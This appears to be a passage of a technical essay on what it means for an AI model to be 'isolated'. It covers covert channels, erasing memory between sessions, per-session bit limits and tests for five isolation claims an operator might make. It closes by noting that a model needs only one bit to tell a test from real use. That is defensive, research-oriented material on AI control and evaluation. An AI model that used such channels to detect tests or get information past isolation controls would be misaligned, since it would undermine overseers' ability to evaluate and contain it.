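To close these gaps, the software could sort the forms alphabetically and release exactly one question an hour, or a blank if nobody has asked anything. The blank is a 17th possible input, which raises the limit from 4 to 4.09 bits. Lampson suggested similar treatment for outgoing covert channels, in which the customer decides in advance what the program's activity should look like and the operating system enforces it, slowing the program down if necessary.

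The menu of 16 questions is also an input. From a question about "the new flood rules", the model would learn that there are new flood rules. Each choice supplies 4 bits beyond the information in the menu itself, and each new edition of the menu would add more information.

### Erasing memory between sessions

The model's thousandth reply can depend on up to 4,000 bits if the system remembers every question, but on only 4 bits if the office erases everything after each question.

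Remembering earlier questions can help the model work out who is asking. Suppose one of the office's 40 staff asks a question anonymously, and the model has to guess who it was. With 16 possible inputs, it can make at most 16 different guesses, so if all 40 people are equally likely to be asking, its chance of being right is at most 40%. If it remembers two questions from the same person, there are 256 possible combinations, which is enough to tell all 40 apart if their habits differ enough and the model has information about those habits.

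Erasure doesn't reduce the total amount of information that enters. The 1,000 replies may still reflect 4,000 bits between them, and a person who saves all the replies can combine them.

An engineer can test whether the erasure works by applying Goguen and Meseguer's definition to sessions instead of people. The engineer records a Monday session and a Tuesday session, restores the system to its state before Monday's session, and runs Tuesday's inputs alone with the same random numbers. If Tuesday's replies are the same both times, Monday's session didn't interfere with Tuesday's, at least in that case. A chatbot can meet this standard and still be useful, because the questions within each session affect its replies. However, a clerk who returns to a case in a new session has to explain it again.

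### Five claims an operator might make

Goguen and Meseguer recommend four steps. The people responsible for a system first decide what security they need, then write it as a formal requirement, describe the system in a model, and verify that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. An operator who advertises an "isolated AI" has usually left out the second step, and could replace the phrase with one or more of these claims:

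| Claim | What would refute it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No outgoing traffic | Data from the system that gets outside without a person carrying them | Web searches, emails and remote repairs |
| No live incoming connection | Outside data that reach the system without a person bringing them | Automatic updates and current news |
| Nothing from after a certain date | One later fact in the weights or the context | Current rules, prices and names |
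| Nothing about a certain subject | Better answers on the subject than the system could give without that information | Harmless material related to the subject |
| At most k bits per session | More than 2ᵏ different inputs that the system can distinguish | Free text and uploads, if k is small |

Isolation can mean that **no traffic leaves the system**. To test this, an engineer can run a program on the isolated server that tries to send out a random number by every route they know of, while a colleague outside tries to receive it. If the colleague gets the number, the claim is false. If not, the engineer has ruled out only the routes they tried, and nobody has a complete list. Passing the test doesn't show what information the system has. For example, some secure networks use a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, and one pointing inwards could supply a model with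 news while letting no data out.

**No live incoming connection.** For this test, the colleague publishes the random number outside the server, on the office's website and shared drives, and the engineer checks whether it turns up on the server or in the model's replies. A random number works better than a news story because the model can't infer it. It would guess a 20-bit number correctly about once in a million attempts. The engineer should also check the clock, because a server that sets its time from a radio signal has a live incoming connection, even if the signal contains only the date and time. Like the air-gapped government systems, a server can pass this test and still receive new reports by hand every hour.

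**Nothing from after a certain date.** The best evidence is a record made before the date. If a developer published the checksum of a model's weights in May and the weights still match it, they can't contain anything from June. The same method works for saved web pages, but not for a corpus that ends in 1930, because nobody computed checksums then. The operator then has to rely on samples. If an inspector reads 1,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no later text, fewer than about 0.3% of the documents are likely to contain any, because a higher share would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time:

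(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In a corpus of ten million documents, 0.3% is still 30,000 documents. The calculation also assumes that the inspector never misses anything. To check that, the operator can plant some later passages and count how many the inspector finds.

The claim that the inputs reveal **nothing about a certain subject** is the hardest to support, because a system can infer the missing information from what remains. Goguen and Meseguer call this the aggregation problem and exclude it from their approach. The permit files would have zero mutual information with the address of the women's refuge only if the same files would have been equally likely at every possible address, and the remark about the bus station is enough to break that condition.

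An operator can still measure part of the leak. Suppose the refuge could be in any of 500 buildings, and a tester who has read the files gives the right one a probability of 1 in 20. The files have supplied log₂(500/20), or about 4.6, bits. One success could be luck, so the operator would have to repeat the test with invented refuges in altered copies of the files and average the results. With enough trials, the average gives a lower limit on the mutual information. The leak could be larger, because a cleverer tester might do better.

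Isolation can be defined as letting **at most k bits per session** into the server. Counting the possible inputs gives this upper limit, which holds however capable the model is. Lampson proposed limiting the capacity of covert channels as a cheaper alternative to blocking them, for customers who could tolerate some leakage. To test the limit, one person can try to smuggle a long random number into the server through the choice, timing and order of permitted inputs, while a program on the server tries to reconstruct it. If more than k bits regularly get through, the operator has overlooked something.

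A low limit rules out most ordinary uses. English prose contains very roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 100-word question needs about 500 bits. A limit high enough for such questions may offer little protection when the system is a trained model.

The limit also restricts only the amount of information, so a model could still learn whether a conversation is a test or real use, which takes a single bit. An examiner who allowed a model only 4 bits per session, enough to select one of 16 questions, would still have to make sure that none of those questions appeared only in tests.
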